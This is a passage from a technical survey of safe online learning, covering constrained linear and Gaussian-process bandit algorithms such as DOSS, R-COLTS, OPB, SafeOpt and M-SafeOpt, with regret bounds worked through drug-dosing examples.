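In the main model, the learner chooses an ordinary action and runs a quantum circuit that prepares all the possible rewards and costs of that action in superposition. The learner can run the circuit forwards or backwards and process its output before measuring anything. Each run counts as one of the T rounds and must use a safe action. One application is tuning the microwave pulse that reads out a quantum bit. A stronger pulse makes the bit's two values easier to distinguish, but it can also push the device into a higher energy level and disrupt later operations. The learner wants accurate readings while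 keeping the probability of reaching that higher level below a threshold.

With such access, quantum mean estimation reduces the error after n runs to about 1/n. Over a million rounds, errors of 1/√t add up to about 2,000, while errors of 1/t add up to about 14. This is why regret can grow with a power of log T instead of √T.

Their algorithm, QRS-COLTS, is a quantum version of S-COLTS. With k constraints, its regret is of order

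√(k + 1) · d² · (1 + (r_best − r_0)/(τ − c_0)),

multiplied by a power of log T. It satisfies every constraint in every round with high probability, and it does not need to know the starting margin. The factor from the starting action is the same as in the bound for S-COLTS, although the √T has gone.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the starting margin must still matter. They consider learners that are safe throughout the run with probability at least 3/4. On some problem with two dimensions and one constraint, any such learner has regret of order

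(r_best − r_0) · min(T, 1/(τ − c_0))

with probability at least 1/2, even if it knows the margin exactly. To move far from the starting action, the learner has to estimate costs to within roughly the margin. This takes about 1/(τ − c_0) quantum queries, compared with about 1/(τ − c_0)² ordinary samples. With a reward gap of 0.5 and a margin of 0.01, the loss in this early phase is about 50 with quantum queries and 5,000 with ordinary samples, ignoring constants.

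The speed-up requires control over the circuit that generates the feedback. If the learner has to measure the output immediately after each run, it receives one ordinary sample per round. Zhang and colleagues show that the lower bound of order (d − 1)√T then applies again, even if the learner can process the samples on a quantum computer. A clinical trial gives this kind of feedback, since each patient yields one set of readings.

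## How much is gained by allowing small violations or safety only on average?

A learner that must be safe in every round has more regret when its starting margin is small, and with unrelated arms its regret can be linear. Weaker definitions of safety avoid both problems, but each permits a different kind of harm. Depending on the definition, the learner may exceed the limit by a small total amount, satisfy it only on average over its own random choices, or satisfy it only in total over the run.

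### Playing anything that could be safe

ROFUL picks the most promising action that could still be safe, then scales it back until it is provably safe. DOSS, an algorithm by Gangrade and colleagues, skips the scaling. In each round it considers every action whose cost interval starts at or below τ and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward, so it is optimistic about both cost and reward. It needs no starting action because it does not require actions to be provably safe.

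While the intervals hold, the best safe action is among the candidates, so, as with OFUL, the loss in a round is at most twice the confidence width at the action played. The cost of that action is at most two widths above τ, since the lower end of its interval is no higher than τ. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of these widths, so regret and total violation are both of order d√T up to logarithmic factors. For two drugs and a million patients, each is at most about 22,700 with the usual noise settings. Neither bound depends on a starting margin. LC-LUCB's regret bound does: it was 79,500 with a margin of 0.4, and it rises as the margin shrinks.

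The example of the single drug with a known benefit shows what the learner gives up in return. In that example, μ is 0.8, the limit is 0.4 and the best safe dose is 0.5. A strict doctor divides the limit by the upper bound on μ, while a doctor who follows DOSS divides it by the lower bound and gives at most a full dose of 1.

| Lower bound on μ | Dose | Mean harm above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 1 | 0.4 |
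| 0.7 | 0.571 | 0.057 |
| 0.79 | 0.506 | 0.005 |
| 0.799 | 0.5006 | 0.0005 |

The lower bound is below the true μ, so no dose is less than 0.5 and the regret is zero. But every patient's mean harm is above the limit. The first patient's is twice the limit, because the doctor has no data yet and gives a full dose. Over a million patients, the total violation is at most about 6,000, by a calculation like the one that bounded the strict doctor's regret at 9,000. Both doctors are equally uncertain about μ, and this uncertainty leads to lost benefit under the strict doctor and extra harm under the other.

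### Counting constraints instead of corners

OFUL's logarithmic regret over a polytope depends on knowing the polytope's corners. When a constraint is unknown, the estimated corners move as more data arrives, so DOSS may never play the same point twice. Gangrade and colleagues therefore analyze which constraints meet at each point DOSS plays.

In d dimensions, d constraints hold with equality at a corner. The same is true at every point DOSS plays, if we replace each unknown constraint with some version from its confidence ellipsoid. Gangrade and colleagues call this activating noisy versions of the constraints. The points where these versions meet keep moving, but there are only finitely many sets of d constraints.

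The preprint by Chen and colleagues illustrates the argument in two dimensions. The learner maximises x₁ + 2x₂ under the unknown constraint x₂ ≤ 1/2 and the known constraints x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0. The best action is (1, 1/2), where the boundaries of the unknown constraint and x₁ ≤ 1 meet, and its reward is 2.

Suppose DOSS instead plays a point where the unknown constraint meets x₁ ≥ x₂. The true corner is (1/2, 1/2), with a reward of 1.5. Let ρ be twice the confidence width at the point played. This point has x₁ = x₂, and both are at most 1/2 + ρ, so its reward is at most 1.5 + 3ρ. But DOSS is optimistic, so the reward must be at least 2 − ρ. Both bounds can hold only if ρ is at least 1/8.

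DOSS might also play (1, 1), where the boundaries of x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ 1 meet. This point exceeds the unknown limit by 1/2, so it can look safe only while ρ is at least 1/2.

Every wrong set of constraints similarly requires ρ to be at least some fixed amount g, which is 1/8 in this example. By the elliptical potential lemma, DOSS can choose wrong sets in at most about d² log²T / g² rounds. In the other rounds it uses the right constraints and has no regret, because it treats the unknown limits as slightly looser than they are. This step assumes the constraints that meet at the best action determine a single point. The regret is therefore of order d² log²T / g.

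DOSS can thus identify which limits matter well before it can locate them precisely. In a trial of drug cocktails, the doctor may soon know that liver damage limits the dose but still be unsure whether the best dose is 0.49 or 0.51.

### Safe to finite precision

When DOSS uses the right constraints, it exceeds each limit by at most ρ, so it can exceed a limit by more than a tolerance ε only when ρ is larger than ε. The lemma again bounds how often that happens. If we count only the part of each violation beyond ε, the total grows like log²T, with a constant proportional to 1/ε when ε is small. Gangrade and colleagues call this safety to a finite precision.

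For the single drug and a tolerance of 0.05, at most about the first 4,100 patients can have a mean harm above 0.45. Their harm beyond 0.45 adds up to at most about 250. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limit rises to about 86,000 patients. The learner does not have to choose the tolerance ε, because the guarantee holds for every value at once.

The ordinary total violation is at most the violation beyond ε plus εT. With ε close to 1/√T, this sum is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on that rate in general while keeping regret logarithmic, because either regret or violation must grow like √T on some easy problem.

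There are exceptions, such as the constraints Chen and colleagues consider, where each unknown coefficient is 0 or 1 depending on whether a drug binds to a receptor. An unsafe action then exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount, and a slightly modified DOSS has logarithmic total violation without any tolerance.

Much of the gain comes from the tolerance itself, not from optimism about harm. Suppose the strict doctor treats 0.45 as the limit and knows at the start that μ is at most 1. The first dose is 0.45, and the doses reach 0.5 once the upper bound on μ falls to 0.9. This takes at most about 4,000 patients, who lose at most 0.05 each, so regret against the original best dose is at most about 200. With high probability, no patient has a mean harm above 0.45, while the first patient under DOSS has a mean harm of 0.8.

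Chen and colleagues argue that strict algorithms would still have regret of order √T if they were allowed a tolerance, because they stay near the starting action for a long time. This claim is false for this drug, but it may be true in higher dimensions. DOSS still has the advantage when the learner has no starting action or cannot set a tolerance in advance.

Chen and colleagues also compared DOSS with Safe-LTS on their two-dimensional example, in 30 runs of 10,000 rounds. In most runs DOSS chose a wrong set of constraints fewer than 100 times. Its mean regret was close to zero, but its violation was about 800, which averages 0.08 per round, or 16% of the limit of 0.5. Safe-LTS never violated the constraint, but its mean regret was over 7,000, more than a third of the best possible total reward. It was still far inside the limit late in the run, so the comparison shows its slow start and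 not the rate at which its regret eventually grows.

### Versions that a computer can run

DOSS has to search all actions that are safe for at least one plausible set of constraints. This set is a union of polytopes and may not be convex, so finding the best action in it is NP-hard. A relaxed version replaces the ellipsoids with simpler shapes and solves (2d)^(m+1) convex problems per round for m unknown constraints. With ten drugs and three constraints, that is 160,000 problems for each patient.

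Gangrade and Saligrama avoid this search with two variants of S-COLTS that play the sampled target itself instead of scaling it back. These variants need no starting action, but the sampled constraints may rule out every action.

E-COLTS (Exploratory COLTS) deals with this by forced exploration. It cycles through a fixed list of actions that covers every direction, for a number of rounds that grows roughly as √T. This makes the confidence widths small enough that any action with a positive margin eventually satisfies the sampled constraints. The regret bound uses the most favourable of these actions, and the learner does not need to know which actions have a positive margin. In the earlier example, current practice had a margin of only 0.01, while giving no drug had a margin of 0.4. The bound for E-COLTS uses the 0.4 margin even if the doctor does not know that giving no drug is safer.

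The bound also contains a start-up term proportional to one over the fourth power of the margin. Ignoring other factors, the term is about 39 for a margin of 0.4 and 100 million for a margin of 0.01.

R-COLTS (Resampling COLTS) makes several draws per round and keeps the one whose best action has the highest sampled reward. Each draw has at least a 28% chance of being optimistic, so at least one of them is extremely likely to be. The rest of the proof is similar to OFUL's. R-COLTS works even if no action has a positive margin, as long as at least one action is safe.

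| Algorithm | What must exist | Order of regret | Order of total violation | Problems per round, ten drugs and three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSS | A safe action | d√T, or log²T over polytopes | d√T | NP-hard, or 160,000 when relaxed |
| E-COLTS | An action with a positive margin | Smallest value of (1 + reward gap/margin) · d^(3/2)√T, plus the start-up term | d^(3/2)√T | 1 |
| R-COLTS | A safe action | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T | About 125 after a million rounds |

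It is an open problem whether the sampling algorithms also have logarithmic regret over polytopes. In simulations with nine dimensions, nine constraints and 50,000 rounds, R-COLTS had a median regret of about 600 with one draw per round, lower than the worst-case theory suggests. Its total violation was several times larger. The simulations used much less sampling noise than the proofs require.

### Unrelated arms

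Allowing violations makes the biggest difference when the arms are unrelated. In the earlier example, the limit on harm was 0.4. The starting treatment had a benefit of 0.5 and no harm, and the second had a benefit of 1 and a harm of either 0 or 1. If the second treatment was harmless, a strict doctor lost at least 475,000 units of benefit over a million patients.

In *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) apply double optimism to this kind of problem. They prove logarithmic regret bounds that depend on the gaps between arms, and show that their algorithms play unsafe arms only a logarithmic number of times. The √T barrier does not apply because a fixed list of arms contains the best one exactly.

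The argument for UCB1 explains the result. An arm that exceeds the limit by s can look safe only while s is at most twice the arm's confidence width, so the learner plays it at most 8 ln T / s² times. If the second treatment is harmful, s is 0.6 and at most about 307 patients receive it. If it is harmless, at most about 442 patients receive the starting treatment, for a total loss of at most about 221.

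The guarantee permits serious harm to those 307 patients, whose mean harm is 2.5 times the limit. It is also weak for slightly unsafe arms. If s were 0.01, the bound would be about 1.1 million plays, so the guarantee would allow the doctor to give the treatment to all million patients.

### Safe on average over a random choice

A doctor who may not exceed the limit even slightly can still learn about the second treatment if the constraint applies to the expected harm of a random choice. The second treatment's harm is at most 1, so giving it with probability 0.4 has an expected harm of at most 0.4. The doctor can start with a small probability, collect data and then raise it.

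If the second treatment is harmless, the upper bound on its harm falls as data come in. The doctor divides 0.4 by this bound to get the probability of giving it to the next patient. Suppose the doctor already knows that the treatment has the higher benefit. With UCB1's confidence widths and accurate estimates, the probability reaches 1 after about 280 patients, at a total loss of about 50. If the treatment is harmful, the probability stays close to 0.4, which is the best safe mixture.

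OPB (Optimistic Pessimistic Bandit), from *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, extends this to K arms. In each round it chooses the probabilities that maximise the arms' average optimistic reward while keeping the average upper end of their cost intervals at or below τ. Apart from being non-negative, the probabilities only have to add up to 1 and satisfy this cost limit. The resulting linear programme therefore has an optimal solution that uses at most two arms, which OPB can find without a general solver. With m cost limits, OPB needs at most m + 1 arms.

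OPB also enlarges the reward bonus, for the same reason as LC-LUCB. If the best mixture is not yet provably safe, the learner can always shift some probability to the starting arm. Any two mixtures can themselves be mixed, so the arms do not have to form a star-shaped set. With starting margin m = τ − c_0, OPB's regret is at most

(1 + 2/m) · (2√(2KT ln(4KT/δ)) + 4√(T ln(2/δ) ln(4KT/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is of order √(KT)/(τ − c_0) up to logarithms. For two treatments, a million patients, δ = 0.05 and a margin of 0.4, it is about 305,000. The bound is loose, but it is already below the minimum loss of a strict doctor when the treatment is harmless. Pacchiano and colleagues later improved the factor to (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0), as in LC-LUCB's bound.

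OPLB (Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit) is the version for linear rewards and costs. Its regret is of order d√T multiplied by the same factor, but choosing the best distribution can be computationally hard. Treating K arms as K separate directions sets d = K and gives K√T, so OPB's specialised analysis improves the bound by a factor of √K.

The published simulation of OPB used four arms with mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. Averaged over 10 runs, regret grew as the threshold fell, and OPB satisfied the constraint. The smallest threshold was 0.2, which equals the best arm's mean cost, so that arm was safe by itself in every test. The experiment does not show how well OPB finds the best policy when that policy has to mix arms.

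In the two-treatment example, the average guarantee permits much more harm than double optimism does. If the second treatment is harmful, the doctor keeps giving it to about 40% of patients even after learning its harm exactly, so about 400,000 of a million patients have a mean harm of 1. These patients faced the same odds as everyone else, but the limit doesn't protect them after the doctor has made the random choice. An average guarantee may be acceptable for a company that wants to limit how many customers opt out of its notifications, since only the overall number matters.

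### Constraining only the running total

A constraint on total harm loosens the safety requirement further, because the learner may expose some patients to expected harm above the limit and offset it by keeping others below the limit. With the single drug, the doctor could treat a million patients as follows.

| Patients | Dose | Mean harm | Total harm relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 600,000 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −120,000 |
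| Next 300,000 | 1 | 0.8 | +120,000 |
| Last 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

The average dose is 0.5, so the total benefit is the same as if everyone received the best safe dose. The running total never exceeds its limit, yet 300,000 patients have twice the permitted mean harm. If cautious rounds did not offset violations, the total violation would be 120,000.

The learner can also exceed the limit first and make up for it later. Suppose a doctor following DOSS has exceeded the harm limit by a total of 4,000 after 500,000 patients. Giving each of the next 500,000 patients 0.01 less than the best safe dose would reduce their total harm by 4,000, offsetting the excess, and their total benefit by 5,000. The excess from learning and the benefit lost in offsetting it are both of order √T, so regret can keep the square-root rate while the final total meets the limit exactly. However, the later reductions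 do not help the patients who were overdosed.

According to Chen and colleagues, Liu and co-authors (2021) showed that a learner can keep the running total within its limit in every round after some point, but it must know a positive margin that some action achieves. Pacchiano and colleagues also cite Zhou and Ji's (2022) extension to kernel models, in which rewards and costs need not be linear.

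In bandits with knapsacks, each action uses up a random amount of a fixed budget, and the learner tries to earn as much as possible before the budget runs out. An advertiser with £400,000 to spend may not care when the money is spent. But if the budget were 400,000 units of harm, the doctor could give full doses to the first 500,000 patients, half of the total, and then stop treating anyone. This would use the whole budget and produce the same total benefit as giving every patient the best safe dose, but with double the permitted harm for each treated patient.

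## Do the guarantees hold when rewards and risks are nonlinear?

In the linear model, twice the dose has twice the benefit and twice the harm. Many drugs do not behave like this. For example, the benefit may peak at a moderate dose and then fall. UCB can still have sublinear regret if the reward function is smooth enough that the result of one action is informative about nearby actions. An unknown nonlinear constraint is more difficult, because unsafe actions may separate the starting action from the best one.

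### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which a function's values at any finite set of actions are jointly normal. A kernel k(x, x') specifies the covariance between the values at x and x'. The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x')²/(2ℓ²)), is a common choice for a single dose, where ℓ is the distance over which values stay strongly correlated.

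The learner starts with such a distribution and updates it after each reading using the standard formulas for normal variables. Suppose ℓ = 0.2, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and one patient received a dose of 0.3 and had a measured benefit of 0.6.

| Dose | Correlation with the value at 0.3 | Estimated benefit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
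| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed the natural UCB rule for this model, called GP-UCB. In round t it plays the action with the largest

estimate + √β_t · (standard deviation),

so the second term is the confidence width. With √β_t = 2, the next patient in the example would get a dose of about 0.62. That is far enough from 0.3 to be uncertain, but close enough to share a little of its good result.

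The kernel k(x, x') = ⟨x, x'⟩ recovers the linear model. With most other kernels, the index can have many separate peaks, and finding the highest one may be hard. Srinivas and colleagues use search heuristics for this step, since measurements in the usual applications require far more resources than computation.

### Information gain in place of dimension

OFUL's regret bound depends on d, the number of unknown parameters. A Gaussian process may have infinitely many, so Srinivas and colleagues use the maximum information gain γ_T instead. This is the most that T noisy readings can reveal about the function:

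γ_T = the maximum of ½ ln det(I + K_A/σ²) over all choices A of T actions,

where K_A contains the kernel values for each pair of actions in A and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

The proof follows the one for OFUL. Let s_t be the standard deviation at the action played in round t, just before its result arrives. The determinant for the actions played is the product of the factors 1 + s_t²/σ², so the sum of ½ ln(1 + s_t²/σ²) over all rounds is at most γ_T. If the prior variance is at most 1, it follows that the sum of s_t² is at most 2γ_T / ln(1 + 1/σ²). The remaining steps are unchanged and give

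R(T) ≤ √(8Tβ_Tγ_T / ln(1 + 1/σ²)).

For a finite set of N actions, Srinivas and colleagues prove this bound with β_t = 2 ln(Nt²π²/(6δ)).

Suppose a doctor chooses among 101 doses for a million patients, with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If benefit is proportional to dose, the information gain γ_T is about 9.2 and the regret bound is about 33,800. If the benefits of the 101 doses are unrelated, γ_T is about 697 and the bound is about 294,000. Every kernel with a prior variance of 1 has a γ_T between these two values.

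For the squared-exponential kernel with d variables, γ_T grows only like (log T)^(d+1), so regret is of order √T up to logarithms, although the power of the logarithm rises with d. The Matérn kernels, with smoothness parameter ν, allow rougher functions. For these kernels, γ_T grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)) up to logarithms. The learner keeps finding new detail, so regret grows faster than √T.

### When the function is fixed in advance

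The bound above assumes that the reward function is a random draw from the learner's prior. A more cautious analysis allows any fixed function whose norm, a measure of its irregularity relative to the kernel, is at most a known number. According to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020), Srinivas and colleagues proved regret of order √(γ_T T) in the first setting and γ_T√T in the second. The extra factor of √γ_T arises because the confidence widths must grow with the information gain.

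GP-UCB's regret bound grows as γ_T√T, up to logarithmic factors, where γ_T is the maximum information gain from T observations. For smooth kernels, γ_T adds only logarithmic factors. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν in d dimensions, γ_T√T grows at least as fast as T whenever ν is at most d/2, so the bound does not guarantee sublinear regret. For years it was unclear whether GP-UCB performed this badly or the analysis was too loose.

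*On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) showed that the problem lay in the analysis. Its main change is to let the penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero grow with the number of rounds, T. Earlier work had usually kept this penalty constant. A larger penalty reduces the information gain by making the estimate less sensitive to fine detail, but it adds bias. For a Matérn kernel, the two effects balance when the penalty grows like T^(d/(2ν+2d)), where d is the number of variables. With d = 5, ν = 5/2 and a million rounds, the information gain falls from order 1,000 to order 100.

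The table gives the power of T in each regret bound for ν = 5/2. SupKernelUCB, a more complicated algorithm, has regret of order √(γ_T T) even for a fixed function.

| Variables d | GP-UCB, older analysis | GP-UCB, Whitehouse and colleagues | SupKernelUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

GP-UCB therefore has sublinear regret for every Matérn kernel, but Whitehouse and colleagues call it only nearly optimal because their regret rate is still higher than SupKernelUCB's. With ten variables, even SupKernelUCB's rate of T^0.83 guarantees little in a run of ordinary length.

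### Expanding a safe region

If the harm is also an unknown smooth function, the learner can model it with a second Gaussian process and use that process's confidence intervals to determine which actions are provably safe.

Sui and co-authors introduced SafeOpt for this problem in 2015 and StageOpt in 2018. Both start from a set of actions known to be safe. SafeOpt keeps two lists of provably safe actions: those that might be the best, and those whose results might show that more actions are safe. It tries the most uncertain action on either list. StageOpt first expands the safe region and then optimises within it.

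They are guaranteed to find a nearly optimal action among those they can reach from the starting set, but the guarantee doesn't bound the reward lost during the search. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, attribute the difficulty to expanding the safe set, which may require trying many actions with low reward.

For example, a doctor may combine drugs A and B in a tablet of fixed size, where x is the share of A. The drugs interact, so the harm rises linearly from 0.2 at x = 0 to 0.35 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0.2 at x = 1. The benefit falls from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.1 at x = 0.5, then rises to 0.9 at x = 1. The harm limit is 0.4. The doctor knows that x = 0 is safe and that harm changes by at most 1 per unit of x. SafeOpt and StageOpt also rely on a known bound on this rate.

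Suppose the doctor treats enough patients at each stop to bring the upper end of the harm interval within 0.01 of the true harm. With noise of 0.1 and intervals of three standard errors, this takes 3,600 patients per stop. At x = 0 the upper end is 0.21, so every share up to 0.19 is provably safe, and the doctor moves to 0.19 next. The table shows six of the eleven stops before x = 1.

| Share of drug A | Mean harm | Largest share then provably safe | Mean benefit |
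|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.50 |
| 0.190 | 0.257 | 0.323 | 0.35 |
| 0.416 | 0.325 | 0.481 | 0.17 |
| 0.481 | 0.344 | 0.527 | 0.11 |
| 0.719 | 0.284 | 0.824 | 0.45 |
| 0.962 | 0.212 | 1 | 0.84 |

The whole expansion loses about 21,400 units of benefit. This is worthwhile here, since staying at x = 0 would lose 400,000 over a million patients, but the doctor cannot know that in advance. If the benefit stayed at 0.1 for every share above one half, the same expansion would lose about 12,700 and find nothing better than the starting tablet. Losalka and Scarlett describe SafeOpt's expansion as "blind" to the objective, and argue that this seems unavoidable when the learner knows nothing about the structure of the harm function.

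### Narrow passages and separate regions

The journey takes longer the closer the harm comes to the limit. If the harm peaked at 0.399 instead of 0.35, the doctor would need errors below 0.001 to get past the middle, which would require more than 100 times as many patients at the stops near the peak.

No algorithm can avoid this if it knows only how fast harm can change. In Problem 1, the harm peaks at 0.39996 and then falls as before. In Problem 2, it reaches 0.40004 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so every larger share is unsafe. While the doctor gives shares below one half, the mean harms in the two problems differ by at most 0.00008. The Kullback–Leibler divergence over a million patients is then at most 0.32, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of ever reaching x = 0.5 differs by at most 0.4 between the problems. A doctor who is safe with probability 0.95 in Problem 2 therefore stays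 below one half in Problem 1 with probability at least 0.55. In that case each patient adds at least 0.4 to the regret, so the expected regret is at least 220,000.

For any other T, a gap of 0.04/√T below the limit has the same effect. Safe tablets connect the starting tablet to the best one in Problem 1, but no sublinear regret bound can hold for all such problems.

If the peak is above the limit, treating more patients does not help. With a peak of 0.45, shares between 0.4 and 0.6 are unsafe, and the good tablets beyond them form a separate safe region. The doctor cannot use observations below 0.4 to rule out that every larger share is unsafe. SafeOpt's guarantee still holds because it compares the doctor's final choice with the best reachable tablet, which is x = 0, but the doctor's regret against the best safe tablet stays at 0.4 per patient.

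### Learning the harm function from a distance

A separate region is out of reach only if data from one side give no information about the other. Suppose the doctor knows that the harm is a quadratic function of x, and its true form is 0.2 + x − x², which also peaks at 0.45. A quadratic has three coefficients, so the harms at x = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which are 0.2, 0.29 and 0.36, determine the whole curve. The doctor can then calculate that the harm at x = 1 is 0.2 without trying any values in the unsafe middle.

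SGP-UCB (safe GP-UCB) uses this kind of information. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, designed it as an extension of Safe-LUCB for learners that receive noisy readings of the constraint, and proved the first sublinear regret bound for the problem. With T' exploratory rounds on actions from a known safe set, regret is at most

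B·T' + √(8Tβ_Tγ_T / ln(1 + 1/σ²)),

where B limits the loss in one exploratory round.

For a harm function with finitely many unknown coefficients, T' is of order σ²β_T/(vε²), where v measures how well the starting set covers every coefficient and ε is the margin by which the best action must clear the safety threshold. Amani and colleagues compare the learner with a benchmark, the best action that clears the threshold by at least ε. If the best safe action is exactly at the limit, their regret doesn't include the difference in reward between that action and the benchmark.

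The bound also requires a starting set with at least as many suitably different safe actions as the function has coefficients. A quadratic in two drugs has six coefficients, so it needs at least six safe combinations. For the squared-exponential kernel, the analysis approximates the function with finitely many terms and requires on the order of (d + log(T/ε))^d safe actions. Losalka and Scarlett therefore consider the method suitable only for finite-dimensional or extremely smooth kernels.

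Even when extrapolation is possible, it can take a lot of data. In the quadratic example, computing the harm at x = 1 from the three small shares multiplies the measurement error by about 99. By a rough calculation with the same noise as before, the doctor would need about 262,000 patients to prove that x = 1 is safe.

Amani and colleagues tested SGP-UCB on sets of 100 random actions in two dimensions, with 500 rounds and 30 repetitions. With a large starting set, SGP-UCB had lower regret than StageOpt and a version of SafeOpt for separate reward and safety functions, which could not reach the best action. With a small starting set SGP-UCB did poorly, and with a medium one StageOpt did well by comparison. A version of SGP-UCB without the exploration phase had almost linear regret throughout. Amani and colleagues chose the length of that phase by watching when the safe region stopped growing,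 because the constants in the theory were too loose to use.

### When harm rises with one variable

Losalka and Scarlett exclude barriers by assuming that harm rises with one variable, s. An action is a pair (s, x), where s could be the dose of one drug and x the doses of the others. The lowest setting, s = 0, must be safe for every x. For any x, the doctor can then start at s = 0 and increase s, taking only safe actions until reaching the safety limit. The benefit may rise and fall in any smooth way.

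They also assume that harm rises by at least a known rate G_cost per unit of s, and that benefit rises by at most a known rate G_reward. The first assumption rules out harm that stays flat just below the limit, which would make it almost impossible to find the point where an action becomes unsafe. The second ensures that stopping slightly short of this point loses little benefit. If the upper end of the harm interval is too high by e, the doctor stops short by at most e/G_cost and loses at most (G_reward/G_cost)·e in benefit.

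The algorithm, M-SafeOpt, uses the same rates to decide where expanding the safe region is worthwhile. Suppose s = 0.3 is the largest provably safe dose for some treatment x, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its harm is 0.34. With a limit of 0.4 and G_cost = 0.5, no dose above 0.42 can be safe. If the benefit at 0.3 is at most 0.35 and G_reward = 1, the benefit at any larger safe dose is at most 0.47. Once another treatment has a benefit of at least 0.5 with high probability, M-SafeOpt stops expanding the safe region for x, and drops x if no smaller dose looks promising either. Among the remaining candidates, it plays the one with the widest confidence interval.

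Regret is of order

(1 + G_reward/G_cost) · (β_cost √(Tγ_cost) + β_reward √(Tγ_reward)),

where β_cost and β_reward are the multipliers for the two confidence widths. This is the bound for GP-UCB on each function, multiplied by a factor for the safety constraint. For the squared-exponential kernel it is √T up to logarithms, and for rougher kernels the learner can use the intervals from Whitehouse and colleagues. In the linear example with one drug, G_reward/G_cost is 1/0.8 = 1.25, the same factor as in the lower bound for that drug.

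In a simulated trial of two drugs, M-SafeOpt's average regret fell towards zero, while SafeOpt kept trying poor doses near the safety limit. The two algorithms performed about equally well on a pendulum swing-up task. M-SafeOpt played no unsafe action in the drug trial, but its readings had no noise, and Losalka and Scarlett had computed the two rates from the true functions. When they tried incorrect rates, conservative ones slowed the algorithm down, and overconfident ones sped it up but risked wrongly eliminating the best treatment.

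### A general condition for safe learning

The linear, quadratic and monotone cases suggest a common principle: playing safe must either add little regret or give the learner information about the constraint. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, state this for any class of cost functions. In their setting, unlike in a bandit problem, the learner sees the full loss function after each round, but it gets only a noisy measurement of the constraint at the action it played.

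In each round, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action from those that could still be safe. A second rule replaces the proposal with a provably safe action. Sridharan and Yoo measure the difficulty of the round by

(extra loss from the replacement) − κ · (uncertainty about the cost of the action played),

for a constant κ. If some rule keeps this at or below zero in every round, the learner pays for safety only while it is learning about the constraint. Regret is then at most the regret of the ordinary algorithm plus a term of order κ√(T·E·Q), up to logarithms. Q is the total squared error of the learner's cost predictions. E is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest list of actions in which each action's cost could still differ noticeably between two functions in the class that nearly agree on all the earlier actions.

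For linear costs, E and Q are both of order d up to logarithms. The replacement rule can scale the proposal back towards zero, as OSOCO does. Then κ is at most 1/τ if actions have length at most 1 and losses change by at most 1 per unit of distance. For example, κ is at most 2.5 when τ = 0.4. The resulting regret is of order d√T/τ.

The framework also covers some isolated actions, which strict safety ruled out when the arms were unrelated. Suppose the learner has a finite list of possible cost functions, and any two of them differ by at least Δ on some starting action. The learner can keep playing starting actions until only one function remains, and κ is at most 1/Δ. For example, a doctor could learn whether a risky treatment is safe from patients on a mild one, if the mild treatment's side effects would differ depending on whether the risky one is safe.

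The lower bound applies when the measure of difficulty stays above zero on average for some κ, whatever the replacement rule. Under mild conditions, no learner that is safe in every round can then have sublinear regret. The proof constructs a set of safe actions whose costs the learner knows exactly, but from which it can't establish that any other action is safe. The learner is therefore stuck in this set, and if every action in it is worse than the best safe action by at least g, regret is at least gT. In the example with a harmful middle, the tablets below x = 0.4 form such a set, with g = 0.4.

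This theorem separates problems that a safe learner can solve from those it cannot, but it applies only in the limit of long runs and gives no rate for the solvable ones. Sridharan and Yoo also show that a learner can play the proposals directly, as DOSS does, if it only has to keep the sum of its violations small. They show that a small eluder dimension is enough to bound this sum.

### Limiting the harm to each patient

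Dragazis and Pacchiano, whose constraint applies to each patient's observed harm, prove regret bounds for both linear and nonlinear models. In their model, the learner first sees a description X of the patient, such as test results, and then chooses a dose x. The measured harm is

g(x) · (c(X) + noise),

where g is a known increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The benefit has the same form. In the nonlinear version, c can be any function from a known class, so a patient's characteristics may affect harm in complicated ways. The effect of the dose must still follow the known curve g, whereas M-SafeOpt learns the effect of the dose from data.

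The algorithm gives each patient the largest provably safe dose, or no drug if even the most optimistic estimate of the benefit is negative. It needs no enlarged exploration bonus. Because the noise shrinks with the dose, dividing a reading by g(x) gives c(X) plus noise of the same size at every positive dose, so a tenth of a dose is as informative as a full one. If the noise were the same at every dose, as in the earlier examples, the doctor would need 100 times as many patients to learn as much from a tenth of a dose.

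Regret is at most of order

√(E_reward · T · ρ_reward) + (1/τ) · √(E_cost · T · ρ_cost),

where the E terms are eluder dimensions and the ρ terms are the squared radii of the confidence sets. For a finite list of M possible cost functions and noise of size κ, ρ_cost is 8κ² ln(M/δ'), where δ' is the allowed probability of an estimation failure. The second term is the regret added by safety, and it grows as the harm limit τ shrinks.

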